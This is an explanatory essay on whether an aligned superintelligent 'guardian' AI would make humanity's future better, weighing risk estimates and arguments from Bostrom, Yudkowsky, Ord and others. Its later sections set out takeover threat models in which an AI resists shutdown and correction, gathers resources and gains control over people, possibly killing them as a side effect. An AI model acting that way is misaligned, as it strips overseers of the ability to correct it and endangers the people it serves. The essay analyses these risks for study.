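# Would an aligned superintelligent guardian make humanity's future better than having none?

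## What is a guardian AI, and what is it being compared with?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligence assigned to protect humanity from catastrophe and powerful enough to do so. It would watch for engineered plagues, nuclear wars, dangerous rival AIs and anything else that could end or cripple civilisation, and stop them in time. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about the idea since about 2001. Whether a guardian would improve humanity's prospects depends a good deal on its goals and on what the world would look like without it.

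Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) rules out the chess computer Deep Blue, which excels in only one area, and the scientific community, which knows a great deal but can't hold a conversation.

An AI is aligned when its goals match what people value. On most nights, parents couldn't tell a babysitter who wants the children safe and happy from one who only wants a quiet evening. But the second sitter might drug the children with cough syrup after learning that it makes them sleep. That sitter is unaligned even without meaning any harm, because an unaligned AI's goals can be hostile, indifferent or only slightly wrong.

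Intent alignment is a weaker property. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its controllers want, whether or not what they want is good. Bostrom counted this among the ways to get superintelligence wrong, since its makers might build it to serve only themselves.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) borrows a very similar definition from Bostrom. For a single person, the equivalent would be death or an irreversible coma. A terrible war might not count if the survivors could rebuild, just as a broken leg can heal.

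The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in the next year, given that none has happened yet. Even a small rate adds up to a large risk over time. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%.

State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example. One is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because the period is a year longer. Transition risk is the one-off risk of moving to a new condition, such as switching on a superintelligence. Bostrom called this step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The term "transition risk" comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, according to a footnote in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

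In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) draws a comparison with a heart patient considering surgery. The patient's chance of dying on any particular day is small, but it adds up for as long as the disease goes untreated. Surgery brings a much larger chance of dying on the operating table, and many more years of life if it succeeds. By building a guardian, humanity would similarly accept a transition risk in the hope of a lower hazard rate afterwards. The hazard that remains with an aligned guardian in place is the residual hazard.

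### Where the idea came from

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), describes an early version of a guardian AI. "Friendly AI" was his term for AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, even after it becomes far more intelligent than humans. In his "Sysop Scenario" (from "system operator"), one Friendly superintelligence becomes a kind of operating system for the whole solar system. People live more or less as they like, and the superintelligence intervenes when somebody tries to coerce or torture somebody else.

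Yudkowsky had two reasons for expecting this, both based on what could happen if every new superintelligence set up its own territory instead. First, even if most were decent, new ones would keep arriving, and eventually one would be an aggressor that took over everyone without impregnable defences. He compared this to turning over a deck of cards until the ace of spades comes up. Second, if defence beat attack, so that no aggressor could break in, a ruler who tortured his own population would also be safe, and nobody could reach the victims.

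The card argument assumes that the decent superintelligences don't band together to stop the bad one. If they did so reliably, they would form what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He uses "agency" so broadly that a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine or a self-enforcing moral code. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which everyone would gain if all held back but nobody dares to hold back alone. Bostrom thought that a machine singleton might guarantee security almost unnoticed while people got on with their lives.

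His definition also gives a singleton the ability to prevent any threat to its own existence. The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) disputes that part, because it may be impossible for any agency to survive the end of the universe. The objection also applies to guardians. A guardian has great power, but how much it could stop depends on physics and strategy, so a definition shouldn't settle it.

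Bostrom argued in 2003 that superintelligence would reduce other risks, and his 2014 book brought the argument to a wide audience. The argument depends on the order in which technologies arrive. If superintelligence comes first, it can help people cope with advanced nanotechnology, which Bostrom feared as a tool of war and terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then survive superintelligence as well. He concluded that the overall risk is lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Yudkowsky had made the same comparison in 2001. It's a good argument, but "great care" and "as soon as possible" are in tension, and building superintelligence early helps only if hurrying doesn't make the transition itself more dangerous. Later related ideas include the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a guardian with deliberately modest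 powers, and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future invention will devastate civilisation unless prevention becomes far stronger.

### Four meanings of "none"

"Better than no guardian" sounds like one comparison. It could be any of four.

Most people probably take "no guardian" to mean a world in which nobody ever builds superintelligence. Bostrom argues in his 2026 paper that this baseline isn't risk-free, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and the background risk to the species looks set to rise as other powerful technologies arrive. Yudkowsky worried in 2001 that when every option frightens people, they may prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding existential risk altogether and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk to a plan with a certain 20% risk. The first plan ends in disaster more than 85% of the time.

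A decision never to build a guardian also has to hold forever. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably develop it sooner or later. If so, the realistic alternative to a guardian now is a superintelligence built later, perhaps with better preparation. Even firm opponents may have a delay in mind. Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic than he was in 2001, has joined Nate Soares in calling for a global ban of unlimited duration, but Bostrom thinks they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. A delay would give safety research more time, but state risk would build up in the meantime.

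Alternatively, many powerful AIs could exist with none in charge. This is the world of Yudkowsky's card deck, with coordination problems that nobody has the authority to solve. But this world does have some protections. Bostrom noted in 2005 that when one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or give its people a model for reform. Under a singleton, where "all the eggs are in one basket," those protections disappear.

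In the remaining case, an unaligned superintelligence holds the position that the guardian would have held. Contributors to the discussion site LessWrong point out that a singleton doesn't have to support a civilisation and may wipe one out on coming to power. Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Almost any outcome would be better than that, so a guardian is easy to defend if this is the comparison.

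The table below gives invented numbers for these worlds. It assumes the aligned guardian already exists, so it leaves out the danger of building one today.

| World | Invented assumption | Chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned guardian now | Hazard rate of 0.1% a year | 90% |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligence | 0.3% a year | 74% |
| Someone builds an aligned guardian in 20 years | 0.3% a year during the wait, 0.01% afterwards | 93% |
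| Many AIs, none in charge | 0.5% a year | 61% |
| Unaligned superintelligence in charge | 95% chance of catastrophe at once, none later | 5% |

On these figures, a guardian now does better than three of the alternatives but worse than a guardian built after a careful twenty-year delay. That last result is sensitive to the hazard during the wait. If the hazard is 1% a year instead of 0.3%, the late guardian's figure falls from 93% to 81%. Two people could agree on every fact about the guardian and still give opposite answers, because one is comparing it with a misaligned superintelligence and the other with the delay.

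### Aligned when, and better by what measure?

A careless definition of "aligned" can also decide the question in advance. Near the start of his 2001 work, Yudkowsky imagines a perfect Friendly AI, which "creates zero risk". He meant this as an exercise before turning to trade-offs. If we used it as a definition, any guardian that did harm would not count as aligned, and the claim that an aligned guardian would help would be nearly true by definition.

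So "aligned" has to describe an AI's goals at a particular time. An aligned guardian is one whose goals match what people value on the day it takes up the job. It may well stay aligned. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal "can be relied on to stay friendly", or at least won't deliberately give up its friendliness, since abandoning the goal would make the goal harder to achieve. But that argument could be wrong, and a guardian that starts out aligned might still undergo value drift, which is a change in an AI's goals, or in how it applies them, away from what people value. It might also keep its good goals but face something it can't prevent.

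"Better" also needs a standard. The crudest is whether humanity survives. A working civilisation is a harder standard to meet, because people must also be able to feed themselves, treat the sick, learn new things and recover from a bad decade. A third standard is whether people have a say over their own future, which means they can still change their minds and the arrangements they live under, including the guardian.

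A future can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A few thousand people in a bunker would have survived, but without a working civilisation. Zoo animals can be healthy and long-lived but have no say in how they live. Bostrom warned in 2003 of a "false utopia", a future that looks desirable to us now but in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. One route to it is lock-in, where some goal or power arrangement can no longer be changed. Existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become, so rule by a guardian that kept everybody alive but let nobody decide anything might qualify as one.

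People already disagree because they measure outcomes differently. In 2026 Bostrom measured them by the length and quality of life that people now alive could expect, and left future generations for another paper. He found that, on that measure, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of the species could accept his arithmetic and still reject that conclusion.

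### Two claims

One can object to trying to build a superintelligence without denying that success would be valuable. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom goes within one paragraph from what a superintelligence could do to the advice to build one soon, which is a large step. Yudkowsky hoped in 2001 for a Friendly AI shortly after computers became powerful enough. He now wants a ban, although he apparently still sees a place for superintelligence eventually. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Bostrom's 2026 paper in *Full speed ahead*, where he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

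The conditional claim is that humanity's expected outcome (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) would be better with an aligned guardian than without one. The unconditional claim is that trying to build one would improve the expected outcome, even counting the attempts that go wrong. In the table, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% with an aligned guardian and 74% without superintelligence. But if an attempt to build the guardian has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of producing the unaligned superintelligence in the bottom row, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 73%, slightly worse than if nobody had tried.

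## What could an aligned guardian prevent?

A guardian can only save humanity from catastrophes that would otherwise happen, so its value depends on how dangerous the world is without it. The best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about 1 in 6 (AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, 2020). That total includes 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, 2020). He put the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 (EA Crux Project wiki, *Toby Ord*). Ord meant all of these only as rough orders of magnitude.

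Ord's total has hardly moved since. In a later interview featured in the newsletter The Generalist, he still says roughly one in six. But the components had shifted when he reexamined four of the biggest risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book came out. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear weapons had risen, while some changes had raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others had lowered them.

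How much of Ord's total risk a guardian could prevent depends on whether other people would build superintelligence without it. If nobody ever would, excluding the 1 in 10 risk from unaligned AI leaves about 7% for the century (treating the risks as independent), so even a perfect guardian could lower the risk by only about seven percentage points. If other people would build superintelligence anyway, the 1 in 10 still counts and a guardian has more to prevent.

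### What the fossil record can tell us

Natural dangers contribute very little to the total. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) shows this using little more than the age of our species. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

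The obvious objection is that only surviving species can estimate their own extinction risk. If scientific ability takes a long time to develop, any species able to make the estimate will have a long record of survival, however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this effect in four ways. In the simplest model, where scientific ability arrives by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias less than doubles the bound. The correction is small because, if species typically died out within a thousand years, the few that developed science would have done so quickly and would have a short history. The method fails only if scientific ability needs a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which the researchers find implausible.

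Their bound covers only extinction, so it doesn't rule out an eruption that kills half of humanity. It also covers only dangers that our ancestors faced, so it doesn't apply to nuclear or biological weapons. Some cosmic disasters would be beyond any guardian's power, but *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* puts their rate below about one in a billion years.

Engineered pandemics have no long track record, and forecasts of them differ enormously. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses figures from a forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, put the chance of an engineered pandemic at 0.08% a year, and their answers imply that 0.2% of such pandemics would cause extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors). For domain experts, the figures were 0.58% and 3.9%. If those rates held for a century, the chance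 of extinction would be about 0.016% on the superforecasters' figures and 2.3% on the experts'. The guardian would therefore be over a hundred times more useful against this danger if the experts are right than if the superforecasters are.

Unknown dangers are even harder to quantify. Bostrom judged the state risk before AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI itself, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book. In the notes, Kenzi Amodei objects that the dangers before AI could be worse than they look. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no alien civilisations, so something must stop almost every planet from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, it is probably an earlier danger than a rogue superintelligence, which would spread through space itself and be visible to us. But the obstacle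 may be far behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, and one commenter replied that a rogue AI could destroy its makers without spreading through space.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

All these estimates could be much too low if somebody invents an easy way to destroy a city. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but it has no way to undo an invention once it is made.

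Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't rid the world of glass and metal, and they couldn't keep the method secret for long because scientists elsewhere would rediscover it. Threats of punishment wouldn't stop people who were willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would cause mass destruction regardless of the penalty.

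The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack in secret, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will misuse almost anything. Improving people's motives wouldn't help much. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, since one person could cause the devastation with some of them.

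His general remedy is extremely effective preventive policing combined with strong global governance. Both would have to be in place before a dangerous discovery, because treaties can take decades and the discovery might be used within hours or days.

A guardian could watch many places at once, react in minutes and hold states to their agreements, but the hypothesis doesn't show that only a superintelligence could do this. Bostrom imagines a system run by people, in which everyone wears a camera and microphone and software passes suspicious footage to human officers. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP, not counting the loss of freedom.

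He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world GDP for more than a decade. Civilisation could recover from either, so the world might be vulnerable in his sense even if the risk of existential catastrophe were fairly low.

### Danger by danger

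A guardian's actions would vary a good deal from one danger to the next. The times in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has experience with a superintelligence.

| Danger | What the guardian must spot | How early | Main means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | An object on a collision course | Years or decades | Spacecraft |
| Supervolcano | Magma building up | Years | New technology, food reserves |
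| Natural pandemic | A cluster of unusual infections | Days | Vaccines, persuasion |
| Engineered pandemic | Suspicious purchases and lab work | Before release | Controls on materials, policing, force |
| Nuclear war | False alarms, crises, arms build-ups | Minutes to years | Persuasion, inspection, perhaps force |
| Rival AI | Large computing projects | Before the rival can match it | Inspection, agreements, force |

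Asteroid impacts are the easiest threat to prevent. The guardian would need better telescopes and spacecraft, but no new science. It would have to act early, because changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it about 3,000 kilometres over ten years, but only 26 kilometres in the last month before impact (ignoring the details of its orbit).

A guardian might invent a safe way to release a supervolcano's pressure, or might find that there isn't one. Even then, it could keep people alive through years of weak sunlight by storing food and developing ways to grow more in the dark. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected natural risks to be "virtually eliminated", because a superintelligence could either prevent such disasters or make them survivable, for instance by settling space. He is probably right, but the fossil evidence suggests that these risks were already small,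 so the gain would be small too.

In a natural pandemic, a guardian might design a vaccine quickly, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and people would have to agree to take them. Even a guardian that understood viruses perfectly would do much less good if it couldn't win people's trust.

An engineered pandemic leaves less time to respond, because an attacker could release the virus in twenty airports on the same day. The guardian would do better to prevent the release. Bostrom lists steps governments could take without a guardian, such as checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, licensing amateur biologists, and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. A guardian could connect a purchase in one country with an odd experiment in another. If the person responsible refused to stop, the guardian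 would need to use force itself or have the local police use it.

Humanity could still survive if a guardian missed the release of a pathogen. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of places where people live and defeat their attempts to respond. A guardian could protect isolated communities and get treatments to them while the outbreak ran its course elsewhere.

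A false alarm is one way nuclear war could start, and the guardian might then have only minutes to convince a frightened government that no missiles were coming. Getting rid of the weapons would take much longer. At the peak of the Cold War there were 70,000 warheads, and both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Bostrom attributes this to the lack of any global authority that could enforce a treaty.

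A guardian could be that authority, or just an inspector that both sides trusted. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord described how the United States and the Soviet Union solved one inspection problem on their own. To prove they were giving up bombers, they could saw the planes in half on the runway and leave the pieces where the other side's spy planes would see them. A guardian might think of many more such methods.

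Disarming countries by force would be riskier. A guardian might invent a way to disable every missile at once, but a government that saw this coming would have a reason to fire first. Ord told Wiblin he doubts the strategy of racing to build superintelligence to dominate or disarm a rival country. A guardian controlled by one country would face much the same problem.

Unaligned AI is the largest danger on Ord's list. The guardian would have to find a rival project before the rival's AI could match its own abilities, probably while that AI was still in training. This will be easier as long as training takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, since both are hard to hide. In the same interview, Ord suggested an agreement between the United States and China that would use physical inspections, matched cuts in computing power and chips that report their location. His proposal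 didn't involve a guardian, but a guardian could do the inspecting. If small groups could ever build powerful AI on cheap hardware, the guardian would have far more places to watch. If a project refused to stop, the guardian would have to cut its power or seize its machines.

However, an aligned guardian shouldn't get credit for removing the whole 1 in 10 risk. Much of that risk comes from the first superintelligence, and if the first one is an aligned guardian, humanity has already avoided that part. The guardian can then prevent later ones from going wrong.

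### Could it stop everything?

Some advocates go much further, claiming that a guardian could eliminate every existential risk "in advance and perfectly". They reason that because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, humanity can't learn to prevent it by trial and error. Removing every risk beforehand would take complete prediction, complete surveillance and overwhelming capability. They think this is beyond human brains and so requires a superintelligence, which they expect to arrive before the other dangerous technologies.

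They are right about trial and error, and that makes prevention very valuable. But it doesn't make perfect prevention possible, and a machine may be no more able to achieve it than humans are.

Prediction is the weakest step in the advocates' argument. They suppose that a superintelligence could foresee every danger by running extremely precise simulations, but they don't show that such simulations are possible. In some systems, such as the weather, tiny measurement errors soon grow into large forecast errors. Inventions are hard to predict for a different reason, which is that predicting exactly what a future weapon will do comes close to inventing it. People would also change their plans once they knew what the guardian had predicted they would do.

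Complete surveillance requires watching every laboratory, basement and computer, and distinguishing a vaccine researcher from a terrorist when both are growing the same virus. For any policing system, Bostrom asks how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from activities people want to allow. The answers depend on the weapon. A more intelligent observer can infer more from the evidence, but someone working alone with ordinary materials may leave little evidence.

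A guardian is powerful by definition, but it wouldn't necessarily begin with practical experience. Ord told Wiblin that a newly built superintelligence might resemble a brilliant graduate, who could enter any profession but would start in a junior job. He thought it might need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the work. Many copies could pool what they learned, but they would still have to wait for events to happen before learning from them. If Ord is right, a guardian might be least reliable in its first years, when it had the most to fix.

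Even a guardian that did well on all three counts would be limited by the balance between attack and defence, meaning how hard it is to protect something compared with destroying it. Suppose that 8,000 people each try to destroy a city, and that the guardian stops 99.9% of them. About eight would succeed, which would be horrible, but civilisation could survive it. If each attack could instead kill everyone, even one success could be enough to end humanity. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 8,000 attempts, the guardian would have to miss no more than about one in 800,000, assuming the attempts are independent.

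More intelligence doesn't always favour defence, because the attacker may have AI too and because some things are easier to break than to protect. Bostrom allows that destruction may keep the advantage in some areas even at technological maturity, and that there may never be a technology that protects against nuclear explosions. In such cases, the guardian would have to keep people from getting the weapon. It could slow down dangerous research and speed up protective research, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. A guardian with influence over the world's research might reduce 8,000 attempts to a handful, and a small failure rate would then matter much less.

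### Why people disagree

The AI researcher Yann LeCun is more hopeful about defence, and doesn't think it requires a single guardian. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) compare his argument with that of Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any attacking AI, which would block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy replies that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance to develop a countermeasure. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, so their disagreement is about how the technology will behave and whether people could recover from its failures.

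That is typical. The study, first released in December 2025, used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one, excluding pairs from the same speaker, which left 9,182 pairs. Of the underlying disagreements, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and found no invented content. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, but the result suggests that evidence about what a guardian could do might change some informed people's minds.

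Koçak and colleagues also catalogue arguments about whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. The most common pessimistic argument, from six speakers, is that AI will make people obsolete and take over the dominant role on Earth. Four speakers on the optimistic side argue that AI could carry Earth's life and legacy into space even if biological humans die, but this would not protect those humans. The most common optimistic argument, from five speakers, is that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, because a superintelligence could neutralise the threats we face from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. This is the basic case for a guardian, and it also needs the premise that the AI would use its abilities on humanity's behalf.

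## What would an unaligned superintelligence do in the same position?

An unaligned superintelligence would prevent some of the same disasters. An asteroid big enough to end civilisation would also destroy power stations and computers, so even a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips would have a reason to deflect it. It would behave differently from an aligned guardian when a disaster killed people but left the machines running, or when protecting people used up resources it could use for its own goal.

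The table compares an aligned guardian with an equally powerful superintelligence that is indifferent to people.

| Danger | Aligned guardian | Indifferent superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Deflects it | Deflects it, unless its equipment has left Earth |
| Supervolcano | Protects food and power supplies | Protects power supplies |
| Natural pandemic | Develops treatments | Helps only while it needs human workers |
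| Engineered pandemic | Stops the release | Stops it while it needs workers, and might later release one itself |
| Nuclear war | Prevents it, leaving people as free as possible | Prevents it by the cheapest means |
| Rival AI | Stops it with as little harm as possible | Stops it, and perhaps everyone who could build another |

At first, either machine would depend on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. The indifferent one would therefore have a selfish reason to keep people healthy until robots could do the work. During that time, the two might be hard to tell apart. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025, argues by analogy that you can't find out whether somebody would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you're watching.

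### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with almost any goal. In MIRI's version of the argument, companies want AI that can finish long, difficult projects, which it can do only if it keeps working towards its objective when plans go wrong. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale. It has no feelings about winning, but it always plays to win and changes its plan when its opponent blocks it.

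Suppose a superintelligence has the single goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible. If somebody switches it off, it will calculate no more digits, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death. If somebody gives it a new goal, such as curing cancer, it will also calculate fewer digits, so it has a reason to resist correction. It has a reason to acquire more computers and electricity because they would let it calculate more digits. People could interfere with all of this, so it also has a reason to gain control over them. The same reasoning works for most other goals, and Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* applies it to just about any aim an AI might have.

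An aligned guardian would have these reasons too. If terrorists tried to switch it off the day before they released a plague, most of us would want it to resist. So we can't tell that a superintelligence is unaligned just because it protects itself and gathers resources. But an aligned one would also care about what people lose when it does those things, including their say over whether to keep it.

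The argument doesn't prove that every capable AI will seek power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that this depends on the AI and the constraints around it. An AI asked to calculate ten digits of pi would finish at once and have no use for the world's electricity. An AI with strong rivals might do better by trading than by fighting. But a guardian's job never ends, and it has few equals, so a superintelligence in that position has neither reason for restraint.

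The usual argument that an unaligned superintelligence would drive humans extinct, rather than only control them, is that people would die as a side effect. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that this tends to happen if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends. Factories might cover the farmland or heat the oceans. AI Impacts also describes a slower route, in which superhuman AIs gradually gain power and resources until they control the future.

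### The case for near-certain extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known version of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Hiscott's (2025) summary of the book, they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

MIRI explains that developers train an AI by adjusting a huge network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Nobody can yet read the resulting goals from the network. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. A superintelligence might likewise have goals that produced good behaviour in training but very different behaviour once it had new options, and its developers might not get a second attempt.

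*Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to the book, gives two main reasons why those goals would leave no room for people. Humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. For example, if training left an AI with a desire for cheerful conversation, it could probably build something that chatted cheerfully using far fewer resources than it takes to keep eight billion people alive.

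People wouldn't be safe just because sparing them would take few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of the sunlight. That is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. People could also cause trouble if left alone, and *But why would the AI kill us?* raises the possibility that an AI would kill them early on to stop them from creating other AIs.

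MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That estimate covers every step from today's AI companies to extinction, so they would presumably give a higher one if an unaligned superintelligence were already in charge.

### Would it spare people if that cost almost nothing?

Some well-known objections to the book are good reasons to doubt that an AI takeover will happen, but they don't help much here. An unaligned superintelligence in a guardian's position has already taken over, so what matters is how it would treat people. A review in Lawfare finds the book's thesis unproven because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI arrives. Astral Codex Ten describes a related objection, that the book's argument depends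 on a long chain of uncertain assumptions.

The most detailed reply on that point is Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. He agrees that AIs with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably through industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would delay that expansion by less than a year, and probably less than a month. He thinks the AIs would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach because of this delay, so a very slight preference for human survival could be enough for them to keep people alive.

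Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI would have a slight motive to keep humans alive at about 85%. The motive might come from its training, or from other powerful beings, such as aliens, that would compensate it for keeping humans alive. He allows a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, several AIs might be racing too hard for any of them to accept one, or the AI might never get around to such a low priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and works.

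After some adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them, and about 5% for deaths in the takeover itself, since killing people may be the easiest way for an AI to take over.

This estimate depends mostly on the 85% chance that the AI would care at least a little about people. One commenter puts that chance at no more than 10–15%, arguing that if developers could make an AI care about people in the right way, it probably wouldn't have taken over. With 10% in place of 85%, the chance that a slight motive exists and works falls from about 70% to 8%. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and I don't think anyone has good evidence for either figure. *But why would the AI kill us?* drew a similar reply from a commenter who put the chance of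 billions of deaths in a takeover nearer 50% than 99%, again because sparing people would take so few resources.

In another reply, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that people could wipe out bees but have no reason to. Bees pollinate our crops, though, and a superintelligence with good robots might get nothing comparable from us. Greenblatt's argument is stronger because it doesn't require people to be useful.

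### Hostile, indifferent, slightly wrong or mostly kind

Most of this argument concerns an indifferent AI, but AIs can be unaligned to different degrees. People's death or suffering would advance the goals of a hostile superintelligence. Greenblatt thinks such an AI is unlikely, although training data is full of material about humans and could leave an AI with strange preferences about them. Under a hostile AI, unlike an indifferent one, survival could be worse than extinction.

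Slightly wrong goals are harder to judge. MIRI warns that a superintelligence given only some of our goals may sacrifice the others to achieve those. A guardian that wanted as many people as possible to stay alive might confine everyone to padded rooms. One that wanted people to approve of it might rewire their brains. Greenblatt counts changes that drastic as deaths if they are made without informed consent. A small mistake in the goal can produce a terrible outcome because a superintelligence pursues the goal so effectively.

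With ordinary software, people would notice the mistake and fix it. But instrumental convergence gives even a slightly misaligned superintelligence a reason to resist being fixed. The mistake could then last forever, unless one of the things the superintelligence got right was letting people correct it.

A mostly kind superintelligence would care about people but also want other things. It might take the rest of the solar system and leave the Earth as a well-run reserve. People could live there in comfort, much as they do now, but they would have no say over anything beyond it. Whether this would last is disputed, and depends partly on how many superintelligences there are.

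### One superintelligence or many

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that "humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence." He argues that an unaligned agent's relative power matters, not its absolute power. With its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger.

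Barak expects the same to hold for AI if aligned superintelligences have far more computing power than unaligned ones. Intelligence helps defenders as well as attackers, and very large attacks may be disproportionately hard. He also rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis because he expects the stronger, aligned side to discover dangerous technologies first and have time to prepare. The restrictions imposed during the COVID-19 pandemic persuaded him that governments can act faster than Bostrom assumed.

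One commenter replies that superintelligences could make a century of technological progress in five years, and that the defenders would have to cope with every lethal invention it produced. With ten such inventions and a 95% chance of surviving each, they would have only about a 60% chance of surviving them all. Barak answers that this treats the attacker's advantage as infinite. The commenter denies this, noting that deflecting an asteroid was always possible in principle but nobody could have done it in 1825.

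Barak's claim gives little reassurance about an unaligned guardian. He accepts that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us. A guardian would be in nearly the same position as a lone superintelligence, since part of its job is to keep rivals from becoming strong enough to challenge it.

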